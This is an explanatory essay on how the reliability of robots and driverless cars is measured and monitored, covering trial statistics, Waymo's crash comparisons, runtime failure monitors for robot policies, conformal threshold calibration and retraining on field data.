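Figure's 420 trials were enough to show that Helix 2.5 often fails in a new home. To handle crockery unsupervised, a robot would have to fail far less often, and rarer failures take more trials to measure. Even if it failed only once in 10,000 tasks, a robot doing 30 tasks a day in a home would fail about once a year.

### Trials without a failure

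Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

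If all 420 of Figure's trials had succeeded and been independent, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 0.7%, or one in 140. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to replace physical trials, reports that 2,500 rollouts of OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work. At that pace, 30,000 rollouts would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. One failure along the way would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two would raise it to about 63,000.

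A robot can also fail the test even though it meets the standard. If it fails on average once in 10,000 trials, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. A robot ten times more reliable has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore needs a robot considerably better than the standard to have a good chance of passing.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this would take ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 275 million miles, without a death. The 3/n rule gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

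This would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. The table gives the miles needed to support this claim and two more demanding ones, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures during the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
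| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row uses the fact that a count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x. A margin of 20% therefore requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, which gives 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate. The third row allows a 20% risk that the test misses a real improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test driving alone to establish, before release, how often their driverless cars kill or injure people. Crashes of all kinds are frequent enough to measure, but developers who rely on them must assume that a car with fewer crashes also has fewer deadly ones. The death rate with human drivers also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a driverless car that matched human drivers in one year might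 not match them later.

### Comparing two robot policies

Most robotics experiments compare one policy with another, which takes fewer trials than showing that a policy is reliable but introduces other sources of error. If a team tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, a difference in results may come from the change in light. A tester who knows which policy is new may also place a cup in a slightly easier position when testing it.

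Toyota Research Institute took precautions against both problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team compared large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks, with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The large behaviour models were trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations.

1. The team fixed a starting arrangement, and the tester reproduced it by matching the live camera view to a stored image.
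2. The tester ran every policy from that arrangement in random order, without knowing which was which, and reset the scene each time.
3. The tester then moved on to the next arrangement, until each policy had 50 rollouts per real task and condition.
4. Other people rechecked about 27% of the rollouts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases.

Running the policies in batches means that a change in the room affects them all about equally. The team also made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, since two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart.

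Success rates fell for most tasks under changed conditions, but the advantage of training on many tasks became clearer. The team ran 200 simulated rollouts per policy and task. The large models with extra training on the test task were significantly better than the single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. The team tested particular trained copies of each model, and the uncertainty estimates do not include variation between training runs.

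Toyota Research Institute states that its statistics assume i.i.d. trials. When it combines results from several tasks, it fixes the number of trials per task in advance, so the combined results are only exchangeable. Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d. and means that the results' joint probability is the same in any order. The team checked that this did not invalidate its tests.

A laboratory can control only a few scenes so tightly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let testers at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, a central server assigned two policies at random. The tester ran both from nearly the same starting position, without knowing their names, and recorded which did better. The team collected 612 comparisons of seven policies.

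Statisticians often turn comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a score θ and sets the probability that A beats B to 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))). A policy with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time. The model assumes the same conditions for every comparison, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty and for how well each policy suits the task. They used a ranking from running every policy on every tested task as the reference, and their method came closer to it than a conventional test with a fixed set of tasks did.

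This design covers far more scenes than one laboratory could. But researchers chose the scenes and used only one type of robot arm, and the top-ranked policy may still be too unreliable to use.

### Stopping a comparison early

Testers see results one at a time, and stopping when the new policy is ahead raises the risk of declaring a difference where none exists. That risk is 5% for an ordinary significance test applied once. If the team applies the test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the risk is about 19%.

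*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that lets evaluators check the results after every trial. They choose in advance a maximum number of trials and a total risk of declaring one policy better when the two are equally good. With 500 trials per policy and a 5% risk, each trial raises the risk allowed so far by 0.01 percentage points. Before the experiment, a program calculates how likely every possible score would be if the two policies were equally good, for many different success rates. For each point in the experiment, it marks as many scores as it can as grounds for stopping, without exceeding the risk allowed by then.

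The table shows how many physical trials STEP needed.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials per policy or condition before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Wiping up a spill, with new and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Octo, with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
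| Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

The ranges reflect different limits on the number of trials. Octo is another general robot policy. For gaps of eight or nine points, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a team would need to allow up to 500 trials per policy, about ten times the usual number.

A large distribution shift, such as a different towel and mug in the spill task, therefore takes few trials to detect, but a mild one takes many. In the first Octo comparison, the share of scenes with distracting objects rose from 20% to 40%, and 100 trials in each condition were not enough to show whether the increase affected performance.

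STEP also assumes i.i.d. trials. In the towel test, the team repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so the result is good evidence about those five but weaker evidence about towels in other positions.

### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator can run 30,000 trials without wearing out a robot, but the results are useful only if they predict how a real robot performs. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot company X Square Robot, describes a simulator with 44 tasks. Its cameras, physics and motor control were matched to the company's hardware. For a model trained only on real data, scores in the simulator and on real robots had a correlation of 0.84.

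Even with a correlation of 0.84, predictions of real success rates would typically be off by about 14 points (25 × √(1 − 0.84²)) if those rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. A high correlation also doesn't show that the simulated success rates are right, because a simulator that overstated every rate by 20 points could have a correlation of 1. And since the figure comes from one model, it is better evidence that the simulator can separate hard tasks from easy ones than that it ranks different models correctly.

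Small details of a simulator can change a policy's scores. Toyota Research Institute found two tasks in which policies did better on the real robot than in simulation. For turning a mug upright, this was probably because the simulator stopped each attempt after a fixed time, while a human tester would let the robot finish.

Rare failures are even harder to measure, because a robot's real failure rate includes failures from causes the simulator leaves out, such as a worn gripper or an unusual kind of glass. Thirty thousand simulated trials without a failure put an upper limit only on the rate of failures the simulator can reproduce. To show that the other failures happen less than once in 10,000 tasks, the team would again need about 30,000 real trials, unless it had other grounds for believing that the simulator leaves out nothing important.

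A learned world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a video model that predicts what the cameras would record after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, and the video model predicts the next ones. Ma and colleagues studied seven such models on eight tasks, using about 324,000 short video segments. A complete attempt, or rollout, chains together 20 to 30 segments, so the total corresponds to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 rollouts. People scored each rollout on how realistic it was and whether its outcome, success or failure, matched the real one.

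For this, it mattered most that a model's video kept following the policy's actions over a long rollout, and the most realistic-looking models were not necessarily the best. Errors can compound as they do in imitation learning. If each segment had a 98% chance of staying faithful to the actions, a chain of 25 segments would stay faithful to the end only about 60% of the time.

A world model also has its own training distribution. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on both failed and successful attempts, which should help, but a new policy may make mistakes that none of the recordings contain. These tools can help a team decide which policies to test in real trials, but they can't yet replace the trials needed to show that a policy's failure rate is very low.

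### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have by far the largest record of robots working in the open world. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

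| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Chance alone cannot explain these differences. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, and a 95% interval for the expected number extends to about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. But the cars' advantage varies with the kind of crash. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo counts all crashes regardless of fault.

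The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths and is based on the death rate for all American roads. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about them.

Outsiders can check some of the work because companies must report these crashes to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crash lists needed to repeat the calculation. The methods have passed peer review. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. This is a useful check because insurers record claims separately from police reports, but it isn't fully independent because Waymo took part.

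### Objections to the human baseline

The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. A careful driver in a modern car is a harder standard, but no public data show how many miles such people drive. Swiss Re controlled for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo only with recent car models. The reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

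Another objection concerns unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. If Waymo does so by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbags are not corrected this way, which probably favours the human drivers.

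The two groups also don't drive under the same conditions. Waymo weights the human data by the parts of each city where its cars drive, but it can't adjust for the time of day. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the five cities have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. These limits don't undermine the result for the streets where the cars operate, but they mean it can't be extended to driving in general.

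### One cause, many vehicles

In 2025, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, which led to a recall in the United States. That December, a power cut in San Francisco left some of its cars stalled in the streets. Neither problem showed up in the crash rates, because those count an illegal pass or a blocked junction only if it causes a collision. An illegal pass might injure a child only once in thousands of times, so the fault could exist for a long time without affecting the injury rate.

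Such a fault also affects many vehicles at once. Among 1,000 human drivers approaching a stopped school bus, some will make a mistake, for a variety of reasons, but 1,000 cars running software that misjudges the bus may all make the same mistake. Similarly, in a power cut, every car in the district faces dark traffic lights in the same minute.

This can make a long clean record almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a city has a power cut once in ten years on average, and each one stalls 500 of a company's 1,000 cars. After a year without a power cut, the company has 365,000 car-days without a stall. If those were independent trials, the 3/n rule would limit the rate to one stall in about 122,000 car-days. But the long-run average is 500 stalls in ten years, or one in 7,300 car-days, which is nearly 17 times that limit. The company has observed only one city for one year, and there was a 90%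 chance that the year would have no power cut.

The average rate also doesn't show how bad such a day is. A small recovery crew could handle five hundred stalls spread over ten years, or about one a week, but five hundred in one evening could block streets that fire engines need.

Shared services can link the cars in the same way. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in unusual situations. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes a minute. About 17 people will be busy at a time, and a team of 30 will usually be enough. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200 people at once. A car that can handle a single dark traffic light with quick advice may then have to wait in the road for an answer. Testing cars individually would not reveal this problem, so a company has to test the whole fleet together,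 at least in simulation.

### New software and new cities

Fixing a software fault produces a new model, which the old miles did not test. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its software releases. Waymo explains that splitting them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. According to Quartz, the fleet had covered over 220 million miles by March 2026, which means it added roughly 50 million in the three months after the comparison's data ended.

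At that pace, a new release could cover 14 million miles in about four weeks. If it had no serious crashes in that distance, the 3/n rule would put its serious-crash rate below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. To reach 275 million miles without a death, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for more than a year, without fixing any faults it found. In practice, it relies partly on the assumption that an update leaves most of the driving unchanged, and partly on its own checks of each release before the cars use it.

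Moving to a new city changes the model's inputs rather than the model. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

The next table applies the 3/n rule to the three cities where Waymo counts no crash with a serious injury or death. The rates are per million miles.

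| City | Miles driven | Human rate | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The record is convincing in Los Angeles and barely sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta, the cars could have a higher rate of serious crashes than human drivers and still have none in 8.6 million miles. Considering this unlikely means relying on results from the other cities, which is reasonable if Atlanta's streets are similar enough. The counts may also be slightly too low, because Waymo doesn't include a crash in this category until it has the police report.

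Predicting the result in a sixth city requires counting cities, as the previous section counted homes. Waymo's injury rate is below the human rate in all five cities. Even if those five were a random sample, the exact version of the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 45% on the share of cities where the cars do worse than people. That bound is far too pessimistic for anyone who knows something about how the cities resemble one another, but that knowledge can't come from the crash statistics alone.

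## How should a deployed robot handle inputs its model cannot be trusted on?

Testing can't rule out failures that occur once in many thousands of tasks, so a robot that works unsupervised needs a way to handle them. Sinha and colleagues divide the problem into three timescales. Within a single decision, which may take a fraction of a second, the robot has to notice that a prediction is unreliable and still act safely. Over an episode, such as one delivery or one load of dishes, it has to cope with conditions that stay bad for many decisions in a row. Over the life of the system, its makers have to choose which of its experiences to store, label and train on.

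### The competence of the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should assess the competence of the whole robot, because the accuracy of its model alone doesn't show what an error will lead to. In their example, a delivery drone that misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is less likely to crash than one that misses a nearby tree. An accuracy test would count each miss as one error. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres a second, takes ten images a second and needs 30 metres to stop. If the bird is perched 300 metres ahead, the drone has 18 seconds, or 180 more images, to detect it before it must brake. If the tree is 35 metres ahead, the drone has a third of a second, or three images.

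To tell these cases apart, a monitor would need the drone's speed and its distance from the object as well as the detector's confidence. Sinha and colleagues suggest using sensors that the model doesn't use. For instance, a simple range sensor would detect the tree even if the vision model didn't recognise it.

They think it is almost impossible to prove that a robot is safe without restrictive assumptions, because engineers can't identify everything in its surroundings that affects the learned components. They therefore treat monitoring during operation as a core part of the robot's design.

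### What runtime monitors measure

While a robot works, a runtime monitor estimates whether the robot's model is currently reliable. Most monitors compute a score at every step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Some monitors check for anomalous inputs by scoring each camera image on its distance from the training images, usually measured between features that a neural network extracts. Others fit a probability model to the training data and flag improbable inputs.

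Engineers can also train several copies of a model with different random seeds (an ensemble) and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign of functional uncertainty. This misses any error that the copies share, such as reliance on the same shortcut, and running several copies of a VLA takes a lot of compute. Engineers can instead draw several actions from one policy and measure how much they vary, which needs less compute. But a policy that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side will produce very different actions even when both routes are safe.

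*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent. When a policy plans in chunks of actions, each new chunk can overlap with the unexecuted part of the previous one. Sentinel samples many versions of both chunks, measures the statistical distance between the two sets where they overlap, and adds up these distances during the rollout. The total grows quickly if the policy keeps switching between going left and going right.

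A robot can also fail without any such switching, for instance by moving steadily but putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends video of the rollout to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they expect these failures to be less urgent than erratic movements.

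Other monitors learn from recorded failures. *SAFE* (2025) detects failures from a VLA's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes when producing an action. The researchers ran several policies, labelled each rollout as a success or a failure, and trained a small network to give high scores to features from failed rollouts. When they plotted one policy's features, failed rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that a detector trained on some tasks might recognise failures in others.

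### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that a monitor should detect the model's errors rather than unusual inputs. A model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one.

Robot trials support the objection. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on LIBERO tasks with changes such as a new camera position or different lighting, and 751 runs succeeded. Their detector for changed conditions, which used only the first image and the instruction, flagged 1,184 of the 1,400. If the robot had not started any flagged run, it would have avoided 604 failures but lost 580 successes.

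Agia and colleagues found a more extreme case in a simulated task where two robots close a box. They tested three monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successful rollouts. With familiar boxes, the monitors raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful rollouts. With boxes of new sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three monitors raised false alarms in every success. The best version of Sentinel's plan comparison caught 99% of the failures with new boxes and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes.

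Detecting unusual inputs still has some value. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, OpenVLA failed in 51% of the rollouts that the detector flagged and in 21% of the rest, so novelty was evidence of risk. An anomaly detector can also work before anyone has recorded a failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents one such monitor, which combines an anomaly score for internal features with a check on successive plans. Earlier test results also may not apply to an unfamiliar input, which is a good reason for caution if a mistake could hurt someone.

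But an anomaly detector can't flag a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same, as with the drone's worn actuators. It may also miss errors on rare inputs that resemble common ones.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so researchers often report ROC-AUC, the probability that a random failed rollout gets a higher score than a random successful one, which is 50% for a monitor that guesses.

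The table shows average ROC-AUC, in per cent, from the simulated tests in *SAFE*. LogpZO, which models the distribution of features, was one of the two best methods in FAIL-Detect, an earlier comparison that covered only single-task policies. *SAFE* gave LogpZO and the distance method data from both failed and successful rollouts.

| Monitor | Tasks used to train the monitor | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
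| Distance to stored features (cosine) | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| LogpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The monitors based on internal features lost accuracy on new tasks, so distribution shift affects them too. SAFE lost less accuracy than the others and took under a millisecond per step, while sampling ten actions made one policy 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) also found, in a test on 600 rollouts, that monitors based on internal features did best.

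These ROC-AUC figures use the highest score from the whole rollout, so an alarm raised after the robot has dropped a glass counts as a success for the monitor. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted only alarms raised by the time the failure became apparent. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, also reads internal features, but from each failed rollout they used only the part before the failure for training. They argue that a monitor trained on the rest as well learns what a failed attempt looks like instead of what leads to one.

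The score is the early detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of rollouts would score 20%. On simulated tasks requiring a skill absent from its training, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and SAFE's recurrent version scored 30.1%. On a physical robot, VLA-TuG scored 47.6% on familiar tasks but 25.8% on a task left out of training, only 5.8 points above random alarms. An AI model labeled the failure times from video, so labeling errors may also affect the scores.

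A monitor can raise a false alarm at many points during one rollout. The next table shows results from Zhu and colleagues, whose monitor combines the type of change, the robot's recent actions and internal features.

| Actions taken so far | Failures with a score above the threshold | Successes with a score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| 30 | 58.1% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 70.7% | 12.5% |

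These figures describe the score at one moment, when the false-alarm rate is about one in eight. By the 60th action, the score had crossed the threshold at least once in 83.5% of the failures and 50.7% of the successes, so a robot that stopped at the first alarm would interrupt about half of its successful rollouts. A threshold for stopping the robot therefore has to account for the whole rollout.

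Sentinel combines two monitors, each of which catches failures that the other misses. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed without erratic movements, the plan comparison alone detected 44% of failures, and the combination detected 93%. On a physical robot that pushed a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. But ten failures is a small sample, and a monitor that misses 26% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten.

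### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that limits false alarms over a whole rollout. For a limit of 5%, it can work as follows.

1. Engineers run the policy until they have 99 successful rollouts and note the highest score in each.
2. They sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with these 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, ignoring ties.
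4. The new score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last five places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

With n calibration rollouts and a false-alarm limit of δ, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 successful rollouts. Agia and colleagues calibrated their chair-pushing monitor on ten, so the lowest limit this argument can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%, with the threshold set at the largest of the ten scores.

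Only the rollouts have to be exchangeable. The frames within a rollout can depend on each other to any degree, because each rollout contributes only one score.

But the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. For a particular set of 99 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 9%, and it is at or below 5% for only about 55% of such sets. Even at exactly 5%, a robot that completes 30 tasks a day would raise a false alarm about every 16 hours.

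The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the 5% limit but catch only 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on detecting failures would require calibration on failed rollouts too.

Podolinsky and colleagues provide such a guarantee with Learn-then-Test. They set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. The method then tests candidate thresholds on successful and failed rollouts and keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If no threshold does, the method abstains, and the engineers learn that the monitor isn't good enough for those targets.

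The team tested the method in 14 simulated runs with different held-out tasks. For false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, it abstained in four to seven runs. In the others, it always met both targets on familiar tasks. A common form of conformal calibration met the false-alarm target on familiar tasks in 57% to 71% of runs, about what to expect from a method that controls only the average false-alarm rate.

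On unfamiliar tasks, Learn-then-Test met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the runs where it gave a threshold, while the conformal methods met it in at most 21% of runs. The comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test because it could decline to give a threshold on difficult runs and the conformal methods could not.

Engineers also need to know how often an alarm is correct, which depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts. If the robot fails in 2% of 1,000 rollouts, the monitor catches 18 of the 20 failures and interrupts 49 successes, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. If the robot fails in 44% of rollouts, as Figure's did in its 30 rented homes, 93% of the alarms are correct. As a robot improves, a larger share of its alarms will be false, and the people who respond to them may start to ignore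 them.

### When the calibration no longer fits

Exchangeability fails when the robot moves to a home where the monitor scores even successful rollouts as unusual. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) set thresholds using successful rollouts of familiar tasks, then test those thresholds on unfamiliar tasks, where the formal guarantee does not apply.

Weighted conformal calibration can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift. Suppose 9 of the 99 successful calibration rollouts took place in dim light, but half of the successful rollouts in a customer's home will. Each dim rollout then gets a weight of 5.5 and each bright one 0.55, so each group carries half of the total weight of 99. The threshold is the score below which 95% of the weight lies. The new rollout's weight also counts, and the method places it above all the calibration scores because the new rollout's score is not known in advance.

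For a new rollout in dim light, this weight is 5.5 out of 104.5, or 5.3%. The calibration scores together have less than 95% of the total weight, so no finite threshold can guarantee the 5% limit, and the monitor would never raise an alarm in dim light. Doubling the calibration rollouts to 198, in the same proportions, would fix this, but they would be only as informative as about 65 rollouts recorded under the home's own mix of light.

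The method also requires knowing how common dim light is in the home. It assumes that successful rollouts in dim light get similar scores in the home and in the calibration set. It can't help with conditions that the calibration set lacks.

Adaptive methods require no assumption about how conditions change. A simple version adjusts the threshold q after each successful rollout:

new q = q + γ(a − δ)

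Here a is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 if it did not, δ is the target rate and γ is the step size. If scores lie between 0 and 1, q stays within a range of width 1 + γ, because false alarms are impossible above 1 and certain below 0. Adding up the changes over T successful rollouts gives

average false-alarm rate − δ = (final q − first q) / γT

so the average differs from the target by at most (1 + γ)/γT. With γ = 0.05, this is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100.

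The result holds for any sequence of conditions, but only as a long-run average. The robot could raise a false alarm in every rollout for its first week in a new home, as long as it raised fewer later. The method also requires feedback on which alarms were false. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so someone has to judge each case or let the robot carry on in some of them. If an unfamiliar home produces many false alarms, the method raises the threshold, which makes the monitor less likely to catch real failures there.

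### What to do after an alarm

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must choose some action even when its monitor flags the model as unreliable. Whether it should stop depends on how serious an error would be. Suppose a person needs one minute to check on a stopped robot and half an hour to clean up after it drops a full pan. If stopping always prevents the accident, it saves time on average whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 30. If the robot would only drop a sock, picking it up takes no longer than checking the robot, so stopping never saves time. A single threshold would therefore suit few tasks.

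Stopping can be dangerous. A drone can't stop its propellers in the air, and if it lands with poor sensing it may come down on a busy road. In the San Francisco power cut, stalled driverless cars became obstacles. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together, and to verify that the fallback doesn't create new hazards.

A robot can also switch to a simpler controller. For a household robot, Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing the policy's grasp with one from a more traditional method, or declining to handle unfamiliar objects. A backup works best if it has a separate source of information. If the camera is dirty, a backup that uses the same camera may also fail.

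An early alarm could also allow a small correction. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the monitor paused a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom, another program moved the gripper towards it, and the policy then completed the task. The team did not measure how often such corrections succeed. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, which could help choose a correction, but on unfamiliar tasks with a physical robot, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always predicting the most common type.

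A remote person can take over when no automatic response is good enough. When 1X opened orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said owners could schedule a remote operator to guide the robot through chores it didn't know. Scheduling works for tasks the owner knows are new, but a robot that gets into trouble halfway through a familiar task needs an operator within seconds. The operator also has to see inside the home. If one cause affects many robots at once, they will have to wait for help, as in the earlier example of a driverless fleet.

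Manufacturers can also limit where and how the robot works. A household robot, for example, could stay away from stairs and hot pans. Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from errors that no monitor detects. The robot becomes less useful, but its inputs stay closer to those engineers tested it on.

### Standards and law

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor or algorithm can't handle a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can respond to a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or restricting its use. They can't list the unknown hazardous scenarios, so they have to search for them through testing, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. The standard thus allows for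 some unknown hazards remaining, as Dietterich's picture of the open world implies they will.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term that fits a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment the hazards from behaviour they intend the machine to develop. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An outside body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function.

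These rules support operating limits and logging, but they don't set a detection rate for monitors. The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover, so its effect on home robots will depend partly on how regulators classify them.

### Retraining on data from use

Engineers can use the data a robot collects to improve its model over time. Sinha and colleagues note that a fleet records far more than anyone can store or label, and that a small drone may have to discard most of its data in flight. Saving data only after accidents isn't enough, because a reliable system has few accidents even if its components often make mistakes. They suggest choosing the inputs on which the model is most uncertain, and grouping data by trip or household so that training can identify features that work across all the groups.

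Data chosen by a monitor are a biased sample. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 rollouts, of which 300 fail, and its monitor catches 240 of the failures but also raises false alarms in 485 successes. If engineers label only the 725 rollouts with an alarm, they see a failure rate of 33% instead of 3%, and they see none of the 60 failures the monitor missed. Retraining on these data would mostly address weaknesses the monitor can already detect. Labelling a random 1,000 of the other 9,275 rollouts would reveal about six of the missed failures and let the engineers estimate the total number missed.

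How the robot is used also biases the data it records. Customers stop asking for tasks it keeps failing at, so those tasks disappear from the logs. If the robot stops or a person takes over, the recording doesn't show what the policy would have done next.

Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6, a VLA it presented in November 2025, on data that included demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over during those attempts. The corrections resemble the data that DAgger collects. The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks the robot had practised, so they don't show how much the training would help on other tasks.

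In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) studied how little human help a robot needs to learn a new task. Their method, MiDAS, gives π0.5 one demonstration and then lets it practise. They did not use customer logs.

1. The team trains the policy briefly on the demonstration, which is usually enough for it to attempt the task but not to complete it reliably.
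2. They freeze this policy and add a small network that corrects its actions.
3. The robot practises, and reinforcement learning trains the small network with a signal that shows only whether the robot has completed the task.
4. Because early attempts mostly fail, the training program uses the rare successful ones more often than their share of the data.

On ten long LIBERO tasks, the original policy always failed. It succeeded in 33.5% of rollouts after one demonstration and 91.2% after practice. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts instead raised the rate only to 39.0%. Those attempts mainly contained actions the robot could already produce, so a company that only adds successful rollouts to its training data may gain little.

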